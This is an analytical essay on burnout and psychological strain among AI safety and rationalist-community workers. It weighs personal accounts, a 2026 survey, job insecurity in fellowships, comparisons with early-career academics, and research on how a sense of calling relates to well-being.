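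Over time, the strategy produces a new list of values, with impact at the top, that also includes calibration (holding beliefs with the right degree of confidence), openness, collaboration and empiricism. Only the two threatened values appear on both lists. The person changes career, friends and hobbies to suit the new list, and gives up designing computer games, which offered novelty and beauty but didn't save the world. They gradually become unable to act at all, at work, with friends or alone. They panic at the thought of the job and can't care about excellent opportunities that arrive.

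Every step in this story is fairly sensible until the person mistakes a useful principle for a motive. The strategy may need collaboration, but that doesn't mean a wish to collaborate will motivate anyone. Strohl doesn't object to acting on useful principles, or to choosing a job that serves the world and satisfies one's own values well enough. The danger is in being wrong about one's own motives. Strohl, who reports having recovered reasonably well from burnout, warns that recovery takes years and perhaps a decade. The condition the essay describes is also broader than the World Health Organization's definition of burnout, because it affects friendships and time alone.

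One commenter's simpler explanation was that many effective altruists come from an elite culture that gives prestige to important work, so they put the cause first for the same reason their neighbours put a law firm first. His colleagues at a large software company were puzzled when he said he would probably quit after his paternity leave and live on savings for a while, and surprised when he did. He predicted that effective altruists from backgrounds without this pressure would hardly burn out.

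Strohl doubted that the two explanations were different, because doing what everyone else does often involves a failure to look inward. Strohl, who found out relatively late in life about being autistic, had always claimed to value independence, and had learned to butcher a deer after being upset at not knowing how. But none of the moments when Strohl had felt most alive seemed to centre on independence, and Strohl now suspects that it was part of a mask.

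Strohl's model can easily explain too much. If someone burns out, it can always be said that they neglected their true values, and if they don't, that their work matched those values. A fair test would record what people enjoy before they join the field and then check whether those who gave up the most of it were more likely to burn out. People who burned out despite keeping their old pleasures would be evidence against the model.

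### When nothing seems to help

Another of Strohl's commenters thought burnout often comes from a mismatch between responsibility and power. The more responsible people feel for an outcome, the more power they need to change it, or their efforts will seem pointless. A junior researcher who thinks everyone may die can feel enormous responsibility and have very little power. Strohl responded by adding a note to the essay saying that the model was incomplete, but was unsure how well the commenter's account explained what happens.

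The commenter strongly supports what rationalists call heroic responsibility, which is taking it on oneself to make sure a problem gets solved. He thinks it gives people energy and shows them options they would otherwise miss, and that some of the largest problems won't be solved unless somebody takes them on this way. But he warns that most heroes in history did not have happy endings, that many more failed and are forgotten, and that the attitude can break people who haven't accepted failure as part of life.

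Valentine thinks the community has also lost its picture of success. When he joined in 2011, people hoped to train a movement of unusually sane and capable people who would improve one field after another, and some dreamed of a spacefaring civilisation. That vision faded and, as far as he knows, nothing replaced it. He now hears people talk about avoiding doom but very little about what they want instead. Oliver Habryka, who disagreed with much of the post, agreed that seeing what a good future would look like was worth a lot of effort.

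Hopelessness can also be a comfort. One commenter pointed out that if the world is about to end, nobody has to face overdue bills or the dishes in the sink. Someone who seems weighed down by the state of the world may be using it to avoid smaller problems that they could solve, in which case their pessimism is as much a result of their difficulties as a cause.

### Pensions and children

In *no one in my org puts money in their pension* (2024), a writer who posts as tobyj shows how a belief about AI can gradually change a person's plans. At a retreat in 2017, an AI researcher told him that machines would soon be able to do anything a human can, but he didn't really believe it. The following summer he listened to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* while cycling, and worried more about sunburn than about AI. In 2022 a cheerful alignment researcher told him at a party that nobody at his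 workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Over the next few weeks, tobyj wondered whether to cut his own contributions.

By February 2023 he had a vague sense of doom most mornings, and pictured swarms of drones coming over the rooftops of East London. He thinks the cause might have been his beliefs about AI, the speed of OpenAI's progress or the many gloomy posts he was reading. But he also notes that it was dark and cold, that he tends to be anxious, and that he had no funding secured for the project he relied on for income. His account therefore doesn't support blaming the save-the-world framing alone.

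Several readers replied that they still paid into their pensions. One explained that savers in the United States can often withdraw the money early, and another suggested that people who reduce catastrophic risk could think of their savings as a performance bonus. A third regretted every contribution. This reader's best guess about when transformative AI would arrive had moved only a little, but Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's video generator Sora had made very late dates seem much less likely.

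Paying into a pension can still make sense for someone who is seriously worried about AI. Suppose a 30-year-old thinks she has only a 50% chance of reaching 65 in a world where savings still matter. If £1,000 grows by 4% a year after inflation, it will be worth about £3,950 by then, and half of that is still nearly twice what she put in. By this rough measure, saving stops being worthwhile when the chance falls below about 25%. Some people do hold views like that. When tobyj asked guests at an event in June 2023 to put their forecasts on a wall, the largest cluster was around a 25% chance of catastrophe in about 20 years, and the second largest was around a 75% chance in about seven years.

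Decisions about children are much harder to treat this way. Valentine hears people in the community ask whether it is ethical to have children now, since they probably won't get to grow up. Someone who stops saving for five years and turns out to be wrong can save more later, but someone who puts off having a child from 37 to 42 may not get another chance. Salamon describes becoming depressed after her own decision, which suggests that the loss can begin long before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

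Young people entering the field make other large bets. A fieldbuilder who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation knew students who ran a university AI safety group as if it were a full-time job and did the bare minimum to stay enrolled. Others had dropped out, left stable careers or moved across the country. Some of these choices may turn out very well, but they put people under pressure, partly because it is painful to doubt a cause after giving up a degree for it.

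### When colleagues are also housemates and friends

That fieldbuilder found it easy to work, live, eat lunch and spend weekends with AI safety people in the San Francisco Bay Area. One well-connected newcomer burned out quickly that summer and moved back towards a more conventional career. The workload alone didn't seem to explain the burnout. The newcomer already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and was now surrounded by people who constantly talked about AI safety.

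The most extreme case Brennan describes is Leverage Research, an independent organisation with a plan to save the world through better psychology. Its researchers lived together, and mostly socialised and dated within the group. The organisation handled their meals, transport and post. Many of them therefore got their purpose, work, therapy, friendship, romance and housing from the same group. Some found themselves helpless in the wider world after they left.

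This arrangement makes the other pressures worse. A researcher who falls out with a manager may lose a home and a circle of friends in the same week, so objecting to anything is risky. A researcher who wonders whether the alarm is excessive can ask only people who share it. Brennan quotes Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many troubled groups. She thinks a major reason people can have very different experiences of the same organisation is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave.

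Being around people who don't share the concern can also be hard. In 2021 tobyj met a machine learning PhD student who thought AI would kill him. Everyone in the student's lab dismissed the idea as science fiction, and he felt lonely and "a bit crazy". A year later he had left the PhD and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him. Since his forecast hadn't changed, at least some of his distress must have come from something else.

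### What happened around MIRI and CFAR

Taylor wrote her essay after Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage, published an account of harm there. Taylor thought that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. She had turned down a better-paid job at Google to join MIRI, partly because alignment was important and partly because the people and ideas were interesting. At first she found the research great fun.

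Taylor writes that in 2017 several leaders came to expect human-level AI much sooner, and MIRI became very secretive. Managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. Taylor disagreed about the timelines, and people told her she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. They also discouraged her from publishing a blog post that estimated when human-level AI would arrive, saying the discussion might make it arrive sooner.

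That October, Taylor had a psychotic break. By her account, it involved psychedelic drugs she took while trying to fix several deep mental problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was severely depressed for months afterwards. During the episode she believed that she was evil and had destroyed large parts of the world. She asks whether this is any surprise, after people had encouraged her for more than a year to think that a blog post could destroy everything.

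Her question shows how the stakes can make a small act seem terrible, but we can't tell from it what made her ill. People in psychosis often build their fears from whatever is around them, and someone in a different job might have had an equally frightening episode about something else.

Nate Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that she had misunderstood him in places. For example, when he said that "we" needed a plan for a safe future, he meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor edited the essay to link to his correction. A former employee of both MIRI and CFAR, who had not enjoyed working at either very much, was very confident that the harm at Leverage had been more widespread and of a different kind.

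The sharpest disagreement came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger. Taylor had mentioned other people in the same social circle who had breakdowns, and Alexander thought she was wrong to connect these cases with the two organisations. He attributed them to a smaller circle around a former head of MIRI, which he said encouraged members to distrust society and take psychedelic drugs. After speaking to the man, who disputed this, Alexander added an update saying they agreed that there had been a group of related cases around 2017 in one part of the rationalist network, and that the man might not have been central to it. They still disagreed about how the cases were connected.

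The people closest to these events disagree about the roles of the organisations, the drugs and the smaller circle. The save-the-world framing could have contributed through any of them, and nobody has separated its effect from theirs. Despite her criticisms, Taylor isn't sad that she chose MIRI over Google or a university, and she doubts that either would have been better for her.

### Why some groups went badly wrong

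Brennan knows of perhaps half a dozen troubled groups on the edge of the rationalist community, and interviewed ten people connected with such groups. The best known, the Zizians, have been linked to six violent deaths. Brennan considers the community as a whole remarkably functional, and says its members usually support one another and hold barbecues.

Scholars often treat the beliefs of such groups as an excuse for control by a leader, but most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their case the beliefs were the main cause. If an action might affect the whole future, almost any harm to the people involved can seem justified, and a member can come to feel like one of the most important people who ever lived. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that this makes small things seem very big and big things seem the same size as small ones. For example, a gunfight with the police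 then feels no more extraordinary than an argument about washing the dishes.

The same belief did far less damage where people had ordinary tasks. Groups that taught members to program, wrote papers for the public or built something tended to work well. Within Leverage, a team that was setting up a cryptocurrency was healthier than the teams that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds. Programmers find out fairly soon whether their code works, whereas nobody can say when a person's mind is good enough to save the world. Brennan advises people to distrust any long, abstract chain of reasoning which concludes that one thing is so important that nothing else matters. The claim that reducing existential risk is the only source of meaning and motivation is very close to that conclusion.

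One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and bad workplaces are common everywhere, and people pay more attention when an unusual philosophy is involved. Brennan leaves the possibility open. The journalist Ian Leslie, writing from outside the community in The Ruffian, accepted the essay's point that the Zizians were not wholly anomalous. But we can't know whether half a dozen groups is a high number without counting similar groups in populations of the same size, such as meditation circles or political activists.

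### Is the fear really about AI?

Valentine suspects that some of the focus on doom has little to do with AI. His 2022 essay describes life on LessWrong as a kind of game that runs on the body's response to danger. In his account, people who can't bear a painful feeling cover it with frantic thought about the end of the world, much as an alcoholic does with drink. The thinking doesn't address the pain, so they keep needing more distraction. He based this on his own experience. In 2015 and 2016, even handling rubbish at CFAR workshops seemed to bear on humanity's survival. This was often thrilling, but for him it ended in severe depression.

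He did not deny that AI could be dangerous, but he wrote that nobody could help much until they had "got sober". Some readers recognised themselves and were grateful. Others objected that he had assumed everyone was like him, and that his argument was almost impossible to answer because he could treat any disagreement as a symptom. One pointed out that people have generally done good work while still dealing with their fears.

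*Consider chilling out in 2028* is more tentative. Valentine now suggests that some people carry a hurt from before they could speak, and that talking about doom is their way of crying out. When friends agree that the situation is terrifying, these people feel heard but not comforted, so they cry louder. He compares the result to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever while it repeats the same loop. He isn't sure that this is happening, and he doesn't ask anyone to change course immediately. He proposes that people stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 still feels "basically like it does today" (June 2025).

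Habryka replied that the date made little sense. Most people he knew with short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so a quiet start to 2028 would contradict few of their forecasts. Kokotajlo said he had expected things to move as fast as *AI 2027* described, but now put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028. Another commenter added that people could learn very little from a delay about how dangerous superintelligence would be when it came. Valentine accepted that he had misjudged what people were predicting. He still wanted to know what anyone could observe in 2028 to tell whether the situation was getting worse or people were in a mood to see it as worse whatever happened.

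One reader thought Valentine's theory could be tested now by measuring how people in AI safety spend their time. The reader argued that forecasting the date of transformative AI grips people emotionally more than it helps them plan, while technical work on how AI models function internally is more useful than it is gripping. Spending far more time on forecasts than planning requires would support the theory, while a focus on the technical work would count against it. The reader's untested impression was that the theory fitted one group in AI safety, probably the majority, and was wrong about another.

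Even if Valentine is right about the majority, the danger they fear could still be real. A woman who is terrified of fire because of something that happened in her childhood may be the first to smell smoke, and others can check whether she is right by looking in the kitchen. When nobody can look, her history affects how much her terror should count as evidence. Valentine accepts that painful feelings can attach themselves to a real problem, and tobyj gives an example. Telling his family over Easter lunch that he was scared of AI was a relief, and it was easier than talking about his career worries.

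Calm has psychological causes too. In January 2020, tobyj heard an accomplished government economist say in a pub that people were overreacting to a new virus in China, and felt a little reassured. A few weeks later, he and his housemates rolled their eyes as another housemate, who read rationalist forums, carried crates of tinned soup upstairs.

The events of 2026 have made Valentine's condition hard to meet. METR reported in November that public AI models could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. These measurements don't depend on how anyone feels. January 2028 is still 13 months away, but the situation already looks very different from June 2025.

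This weakens the suggestion that talk of rapid progress is only a Shepard tone. It doesn't refute the rest of Valentine's argument, because a person can be right about how fast AI is progressing and still use that belief to avoid some other pain. The speed of progress also doesn't by itself prove whether the outcome will be catastrophic or safe.

### People who felt better

Taking up the mission was a relief for some people. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the rationalist community and moved into Benton House, its first group house. He told Brennan that the sense of doing something really important brought "a big upswing in my mood". When he was tired in the morning, he reminded himself that the future of the universe depended on him getting up, going to bed on time and learning to program.

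The same thought torments other people, and Brennan thinks Blume fared better because of the people around him. The community helped him turn his idealism into skills and a more stable life. Former members of functional groups like Benton House remember learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing a rationalist version of a TV quiz show. The mission gave them a reason to do things that would have been good for them anyway.

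Others enjoy the work itself or feel more alive because of the danger. In the discussion of Valentine's post, one person said putting on LessOnline, a gathering of writers, appealed more than seeing Paris or playing the new Zelda game. A reader of *no one in my org puts money in their pension* compared the possibility of doom to the terminal diagnosis in the film *Living*, after which a man rediscovers his life. This reader thought love of life was a better motive for reducing existential risk than fear of death.

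These people may have already been cheerful, or may have written while the feeling was new. Luisa Rodriguez heard from therapists that an early high is common. Blume, who has had years to think about it, says nobody can live like that forever and "you burn out on it eventually". He now works as a programmer and gives some of his income to AI safety and some to global health.

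## How common is burnout in AI safety, and what explains it?

Nobody knows what share of people in AI safety are burned out. The most direct evidence is the 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's team, in which 59% of respondents reported some experience of burnout. At most about 110 people answered, and some of them work on animal welfare or other causes.

### What the 2026 survey found

Greenberg presented the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast. His team surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. About 60 to 110 people answered each question; the number varied because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

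The team asked them which psychological challenges they faced from a list. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer reported loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), difficulties with other people (28%) and fear of death (22%). The median respondent ticked six challenges.

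Fifty-two percent said these problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, the two clinical conditions Greenberg discussed. When Luisa Rodriguez found this surprising, Greenberg replied that the two disorders are particular patterns of suffering, and that people can struggle badly without fitting either.

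One respondent described swinging between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". Therapists told Rodriguez that they see more of this cycle as people spend longer working on these problems. If they are right, a survey of people who mostly have less than ten years' experience may miss some of the worst cases.

### Why 59% isn't the burnout rate

People chose whether to answer questions about the psychological difficulty of their work, and those who find it difficult probably had more reason to take part. Even in a random sample of 80 people, a result of 59% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 70%.

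Self-selection can make burnout look more common than it is. Suppose a survey reaches 400 people, of whom 120, or 30%, are burned out. If 48 of those 120 reply but only 34 of the other 280 do, 59% of the 82 respondents will be burned out. Self-selection can also hide burnout, because exhausted people may ignore an optional questionnaire or abandon it halfway, and people who have left the field may never receive it. Readers can't tell from the answers alone which effect was larger.

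The tick-list also doesn't show how bad something was or how long it lasted. Someone who had one dreadful month three years ago might tick the same box as someone who can't face work today. Greenberg pointed out that the most common challenges aren't necessarily the most severe. He also said that burnout can mean anything from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function. A standard burnout questionnaire would separate exhaustion, cynicism and reduced efficacy.

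People can also report the same problem several times. A researcher who lies awake on Sunday night worrying that she should have worked that afternoon could reasonably tick guilt, anxiety and difficulty switching off.

The survey also had no comparison group. Many nurses, lawyers and teachers would probably tick "burnout" too, and unless they are given the same list, we can't tell from the 59% figure whether AI safety is unusually hard on people. The published figures don't separate AI safety from the other causes either. Julian Hazell, who works in AI safety and wrote about the results, assumed that the AI safety respondents resembled the rest or were worse off, but he hadn't checked. A breakdown by cause would take little work to produce, but with about 40 people in each of two groups, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

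The survey still shows that the personal essays about burnout don't come from a handful of unusual people. Depending on how many people answered the question, the 45% who have thought about cutting back or leaving amount to between 27 and 50 people.

### Leave and resignations

On 22 September 2026, the Financial Times reported that several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute had taken leave or received counselling for psychological difficulties. The institute tests the most advanced AI models independently of the companies that build them. According to a Korean summary by 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), four people familiar with the situation pointed to intensive testing before the release of new models and to how fast the technology was spreading and improving.

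The story has only four sources, and "several" is vague. AISI, as the institute is known, has more than 100 technical staff, so five of them on leave would be less than 5%. In any organisation of that size, some people will be struggling at any time, often because of a divorce or a death in the family. To judge whether the rate is high, we would need the number of people on leave and a figure from a similar employer. The story is more useful as evidence about causes, since its sources apparently knew the staff and mentioned their workload and the speed of AI progress.

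The Korean headline also mentions AI developers taking sick leave and resigning one after another. But the four people were describing the institute, so their accounts are not evidence about the companies.

Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab who previously worked at OpenAI, announced in 2026 that she was stepping down because of long-term stress and health problems. She told colleagues that she could no longer keep up the pace a start-up demands. She also said she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than in any other period of her life.

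Weng's case appears in IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* ("Behind the AI race, workers' health becomes the new cost", 2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. It groups her with Fidji Simo of OpenAI and Greg Yang of xAI, who also gave up full-time roles for health reasons. Simo has a chronic condition that causes palpitations, dizziness and fainting, and Yang has Lyme disease, so their cases are weak evidence that competition makes people ill. Weng's is stronger evidence because she blamed stress and the pace of work. None of the three mentions fear of what AI might do in the quoted statements, which suggests that an AI job can exhaust people even when they aren't troubled by extinction.

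### How much work does the field lose?

Hazell asked Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, to roughly calculate how much these problems reduce the field's output. The model estimated a loss of 6 to 7%, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between about 3 and 13%. For a field of 1,000 full-time workers, a 6.5% loss is equivalent to losing 65 of them. Hazell said he had only skimmed the model's report. He found the conclusion fairly reasonable, though he guessed that the real loss was larger.

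Any such estimate must be uncertain. Suppose 52% of people are less effective because of these problems, as the survey found, and each loses an eighth of their output. The field then loses 6.5%. But "at least moderately" could also mean a twentieth or a quarter, which would give losses of 2.6% or 13%. If the survey overstated the share of people affected by a factor of two, all these figures would halve. The model's estimate may have been calculated differently, but it still had to depend on guesses, because nobody has measured how much less work these people do.

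Hazell also thought the field should be willing to pay at least millions of dollars for something that recovered one percentage point of output, though he called his reasoning "fake math". In a field of 1,000 workers, one per cent of output is roughly the work of ten people. If each costs $200,000 a year, that work costs $2 million a year, so the lower end of his figure is plausible, assuming the recovered work is worth what employers pay for it.

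One reader objected that an estimate of output lost to anxiety can't show whether believing the stakes are high reduces the amount of work people do. The belief makes people anxious, but it also makes them change careers and work hard.

### Are AI safety workers worse off than academics?

In the discussion of Hazell's post, Bene, a commenter from outside the field, doubted that AI safety was unusually harmful. People in early academic careers also tend to be young and ambitious, and they compete for status in jobs with few boundaries. Bene used an AI model to find comparison figures, which came from six pieces of research:

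- a 2019 survey by the journal *Nature* of 6,320 PhD students
- a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdocs, who are researchers in temporary posts after a PhD
- a meta-analysis, which pools earlier results, covering 15,626 PhD students in nine studies
- a study of 302 PhD students in Australia
- a study of 222 doctoral researchers in the Berlin area
- a study of 62 psychology students at one Canadian university

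The last of these is too small and too narrow to represent academia. The table shows some of the others' results alongside Greenberg's.

| Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics | Who the academics were |
|---|---|---|
| 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns | 6,320 PhD students |
| 60% reported imposter syndrome | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts | 302 Australian PhD students |
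| 54% reported anxiety or worry | 39.3% reported symptoms of an anxiety disorder | 7,600 postdocs |
| 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 26.5% reported symptoms of a depressive disorder | 7,600 postdocs |
| 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% were severely or very severely lonely, during the Covid pandemic | 222 Berlin doctoral researchers |
| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns | 7,600 postdocs |

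The 54% and the 39.3% shouldn't be compared directly, because the first measures worry about work, which is much more common than the anxiety disorder symptoms measured by the second. Comparing the clinical results from both groups is fairer. Very few of Greenberg's respondents seemed to have a disorder, whereas 39.3% of the postdocs reported symptoms of one, and the meta-analysis found clinically significant anxiety in 17% of PhD students.

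On that comparison, the academics look worse off. They may also be worse off in the last row, since considering leaving is more drastic than considering cutting back. But the studies use different questionnaires and thresholds, which may explain much of the gap between 39.3% and 17%, and Greenberg's respondents weren't a representative sample of any group. The figures give no good reason to think that AI safety is harder on people than a PhD, but they don't show that it is easier.

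Another commenter accepted that the rates were similar but drew the opposite conclusion from Bene's. The commenter argued that academia is notorious for low pay, insecure jobs and too many PhDs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as anxious and lonely without those pressures, constantly thinking about catastrophe may be what is wearing them down. This would be a good argument if both premises were true, but the table can't establish that the rates are similar, and Bene replied that many AI safety jobs aren't secure.

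### Short contracts and repeated rejection

Bene describes much of AI safety as a gig economy. At least 2,000 research fellowships are expected in 2026, which suggests that temporary positions are a large part of the field, although a yearly intake can't be compared directly with the size of the workforce.

Many of these programmes last nine weeks to five months, after which fellows have to apply for an extension, a grant, another fellowship or a job. Postdocs are insecure too, but their funding generally lasts a year or more. Bene concedes that some fellowships pay quite well, so they resemble academia more in their insecurity than in low pay.

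MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants in 2024 and has accepted 4 to 7% more recently. Its co-director has said that many of the people it rejects are proficient researchers with no better options. Someone with a 5% chance of getting into each of ten such programmes would have about a 60% chance of being rejected by all ten, if the decisions were independent. Those rejections would be weak evidence of the person's ability, but they could easily cause imposter syndrome.

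People who get into MATS can still struggle to find work afterwards. About three-quarters of fellows now continue into an extension of six to twelve months. MATS followed up one group of 18 people five months after their extension and found six doing independent research, four in PhD programmes, three at established organisations and three unemployed. It attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of safety jobs. In MATS interviews in late 2025, hiring managers and funders described organisations that hired only senior people who could work almost unsupervised, and said that AI labs filled most roles internally.

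MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni stay in AI safety. Bene suspects that many of them are moving from one temporary position to another, but the evidence is mixed. Among 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another fellowship at some point and 11.1% had done another one afterwards, so most had done only one. They may have moved to short grants instead, but the figures don't show that. Bene found no published count of people in the field with stable jobs.

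Insecurity also doesn't explain every case. AISI has £66 million a year and long-term resource commitments, so its staff have less reason than a fellow on a three-month stipend to fear that the money will run out, but some of them apparently still needed leave. Individual staff may still be on fixed-term contracts, but heavy workloads can also exhaust people whose jobs are secure.

Bene's figures make it likely that insecurity adds to the strain in AI safety, because the same conditions are common in academia, where many people struggle. Measuring how much it adds would require comparing burnout among fellows with burnout among permanent staff who do similar work.

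### Weak management

The fieldbuilder who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation noticed that several residents on the same programme were surprised by how poorly some senior people collaborated. These senior people didn't always make their expectations clear, communicated badly, and sometimes neglected tasks that weren't urgent. Some were extremely effective in a crisis but much less reliable the rest of the time.

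These are impressions from one summer at one intense workplace, and every industry has bad managers. But the fieldbuilder offers a plausible reason why they might be more common in AI safety. People who believe they are in a constant emergency may admire colleagues who respond well to crises and come to see clear instructions and useful feedback as unimportant.

If so, the moral stakes may contribute to burnout through its ordinary causes. Suppose Mara's manager is so absorbed in an urgent safety test that he forgets to tell her what he needs, and she wastes a week on the wrong experiment. She would be right to blame him for her exhaustion, but he might have managed her better if they had both worked on accounting software. The stakes may also increase competition by attracting far more applicants than there are jobs. A study could therefore find that bad management and rejection predict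 burnout better than fear of extinction does, even if belief in the stakes helped cause both.

### Do the stakes add anything?

Several people think the stakes also wear people out directly. One survey respondent wrote that because the need is unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". A senior programme manager suggested to the fieldbuilder that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the stakes make it harder to disengage. If this is right, people who think more depends on their work should burn out more often than others who work the same hours in similar jobs.

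A commenter on Hazell's post had cared about poverty and animal welfare, but said that only AI safety had made them feel viscerally sad about how badly the world chooses its priorities. Differences in temperament between people can't explain this, because the commenter was comparing their own reactions to different causes. But the commenter also said that people outside the main hubs find very little understanding from those around them, and that they themselves might have been better at compartmentalising the other causes. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from the risk of extinction.

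Comparing people in AI safety with the animal welfare workers in Greenberg's survey could help explain burnout in AI safety. Animal welfare work involves enormous suffering and there is always more to do, but factory farming doesn't threaten the lives of the workers and their families. If they feel as burned out as people in AI safety, an open-ended moral duty may contribute more to burnout than the danger of extinction does.

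Bene thinks people in the field have a motive to blame their burnout on the stakes, because it is more flattering to attribute it to worry about humanity's future than to bad working hours and a competitive job market. This is a good reason to examine the explanation carefully, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is wrong.

Another possibility is that people prone to worry are more likely to choose the field. Greenberg says he has had a "worrier brain" all his life and used to have trouble enjoying his weekends. AE Studio's finding that alignment researchers score high on neuroticism fits this explanation, but it doesn't show whether the worrying or the work came first.

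The sense of falling short isn't new or specific to AI. Some effective altruists reported in a 2015 survey that they felt insecure about not being "EA enough." Very few people worked full time on AI risk then, so nearly all of these respondents must have been doing something else. Their answers suggest that the movement's culture, or the kind of person it attracts, was already causing some of the strain, although the question didn't measure burnout.

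At present, the ordinary causes of burnout, such as insecure work and rejection, are better documented than the moral ones. MATS can count its applicants and funders know how long their grants last, whereas the evidence about how the stakes affect people consists mostly of what they say about their own feelings. The ordinary causes are therefore a reasonable place to start looking, but the better records don't show that they are the larger cause, because they are also easier to measure.

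### What kind of study would settle it?

Researchers would need to start with people who haven't yet entered the field. They could ask all applicants to a group of fellowships to complete a personality test and a standard burnout questionnaire about their current work or studies. They could then contact the same people every six months for three years, including those the fellowships rejected and those who later left AI safety.

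Each time, they would record how many hours people worked, how many months of pay they could count on, how many rejections they had received and how well their managers treated them. They would also ask how likely people thought a catastrophe was, how soon they expected it and how responsible they felt for preventing it. The questions about likelihood and responsibility would need to be separate, because a person may think AI will probably kill everyone and still not feel that stopping it is their job.

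The same questionnaire should go to postdocs, people working on animal welfare, and machine learning engineers who aren't worried about extinction. The explanations predict different results:

| Change in someone's life | If insecurity is the main cause | If the stakes are the main cause | If the field attracts worriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| They get a permanent job but keep the same beliefs | Burnout falls | Burnout changes little | Burnout changes little |
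| They come to expect catastrophe sooner but keep the same job | Burnout changes little | Burnout rises | Burnout changes little |
| They move to an equally insecure job elsewhere and stop feeling responsible for AI risk | Burnout changes little | Burnout falls | Burnout changes little |

Real results would be messier, partly because more than one explanation is probably true. For example, a worrier might burn out only when a grant is about to end. Burnout could also make someone more pessimistic about AI. Measuring both repeatedly would help show which came first.

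An experiment would give stronger evidence about whether insecure funding causes burnout. A funder could randomly assign six-month or two-year grants to applicants it rated equally highly. If it otherwise treated the two groups the same, a large difference in burnout between them would probably be due to grant length.

Researchers can't randomly assign people a belief in extinction risk, but they could measure stress shortly before and after the release of a powerful new model. They would ideally study people whose workload doesn't depend on the release. AISI staff would be a poor choice, because a release means extra testing for them as well as alarming news.

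The study would have to be much larger than Greenberg's. Suppose 30% of people on long contracts and 45% of people on short ones are burned out. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 160 people in each group. Dividing both groups again by how much people think is at stake would require around 640 people in total. The field now takes in over 2,000 fellows a year, so a study of that size is possible if the largest programmes cooperate.

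Smaller projects could start sooner. Bene proposes surveying new entrants about how they found funding and work, and argues that one change to how the field employs people would be more efficient than supporting each struggling person separately. The fieldbuilder from Constellation planned to conduct about twenty interviews in the autumn of 2026 with people in AI safety and some of their relatives, friends and former colleagues. That is too few to measure how common burnout is, but people who knew a researcher before they joined the field may be able to say whether the researcher was always this anxious.

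## Does a sense of mission protect workers or wear them out?

On average, people who feel called to their work enjoy their jobs more than other workers do and are slightly less worn out. But in some occupations, people with strong callings also accept lower pay, give up more of their free time and sleep badly. A calling is work that someone feels they are meant to do, often with a sense of duty to others. Many people who hope to save the world through AI safety would fit that description, but most of the research on callings is about other jobs, such as nursing, music and zookeeping.

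### Happier on average

*Outcomes of Meaningful Work* (Allan, Batz-Barbarich and colleagues, 2019) pooled results from 44 articles covering 23,144 people. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means two things are unrelated, finding work meaningful had correlations of 0.70 or more with engagement, commitment and job satisfaction, which is very high for psychology. People with meaningful work also tended to report better health and more satisfaction with life, and were less likely to want to leave their jobs, with correlations between about 0.4 and 0.5 in size.

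*Calling and the Good Life* (Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues, 2023) did the same for callings, using 201 papers and 185,857 people. The table's last column shows where the correlation would probably fall in a new study of a different group.

| What people reported | Average correlation with a calling | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Finding work meaningful | 0.61 | 0.23 to 0.83 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.68 |
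| Purpose and belonging in life | 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.63 |
| Life satisfaction and good mood | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.46 |
| Strain, such as burnout, anxiety or poor health | −0.23 | −0.54 to 0.13 |

A correlation of −0.23 is fairly small. If researchers divided workers into two equal groups by the strength of their calling, about 43% of the group with stronger callings would have above-average strain, compared with 57% of the other group. The correlation's likely range includes positive numbers, so in some groups people with stronger callings may be more strained.

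These correlations don't prove that a calling protects anyone. Most of the studies used a single survey in which people rated themselves. A kind manager may be the reason a nurse loves her job and sleeps well. Exhaustion may also make a nurse stop finding the work meaningful. The surveys also miss nurses who burned out and left.

The questionnaires for calling and meaning also overlap. Musicians who take one common calling scale are asked whether their existence would be much less meaningful without music. Those who say yes can be expected to find music meaningful too.

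Only one of the scales that Dobrow and colleagues describe comes close to measuring whether work is a person's only source of meaning. It includes a statement about being so obsessed with a future career that sometimes nothing else is interesting, and it appears in 3% of the papers. More popular scales measure whether people enjoy talking about their work or see it as a way to meet the needs of others. The averages therefore mostly describe people for whom work is very important, and we can't learn much from them about people for whom it is all that matters.

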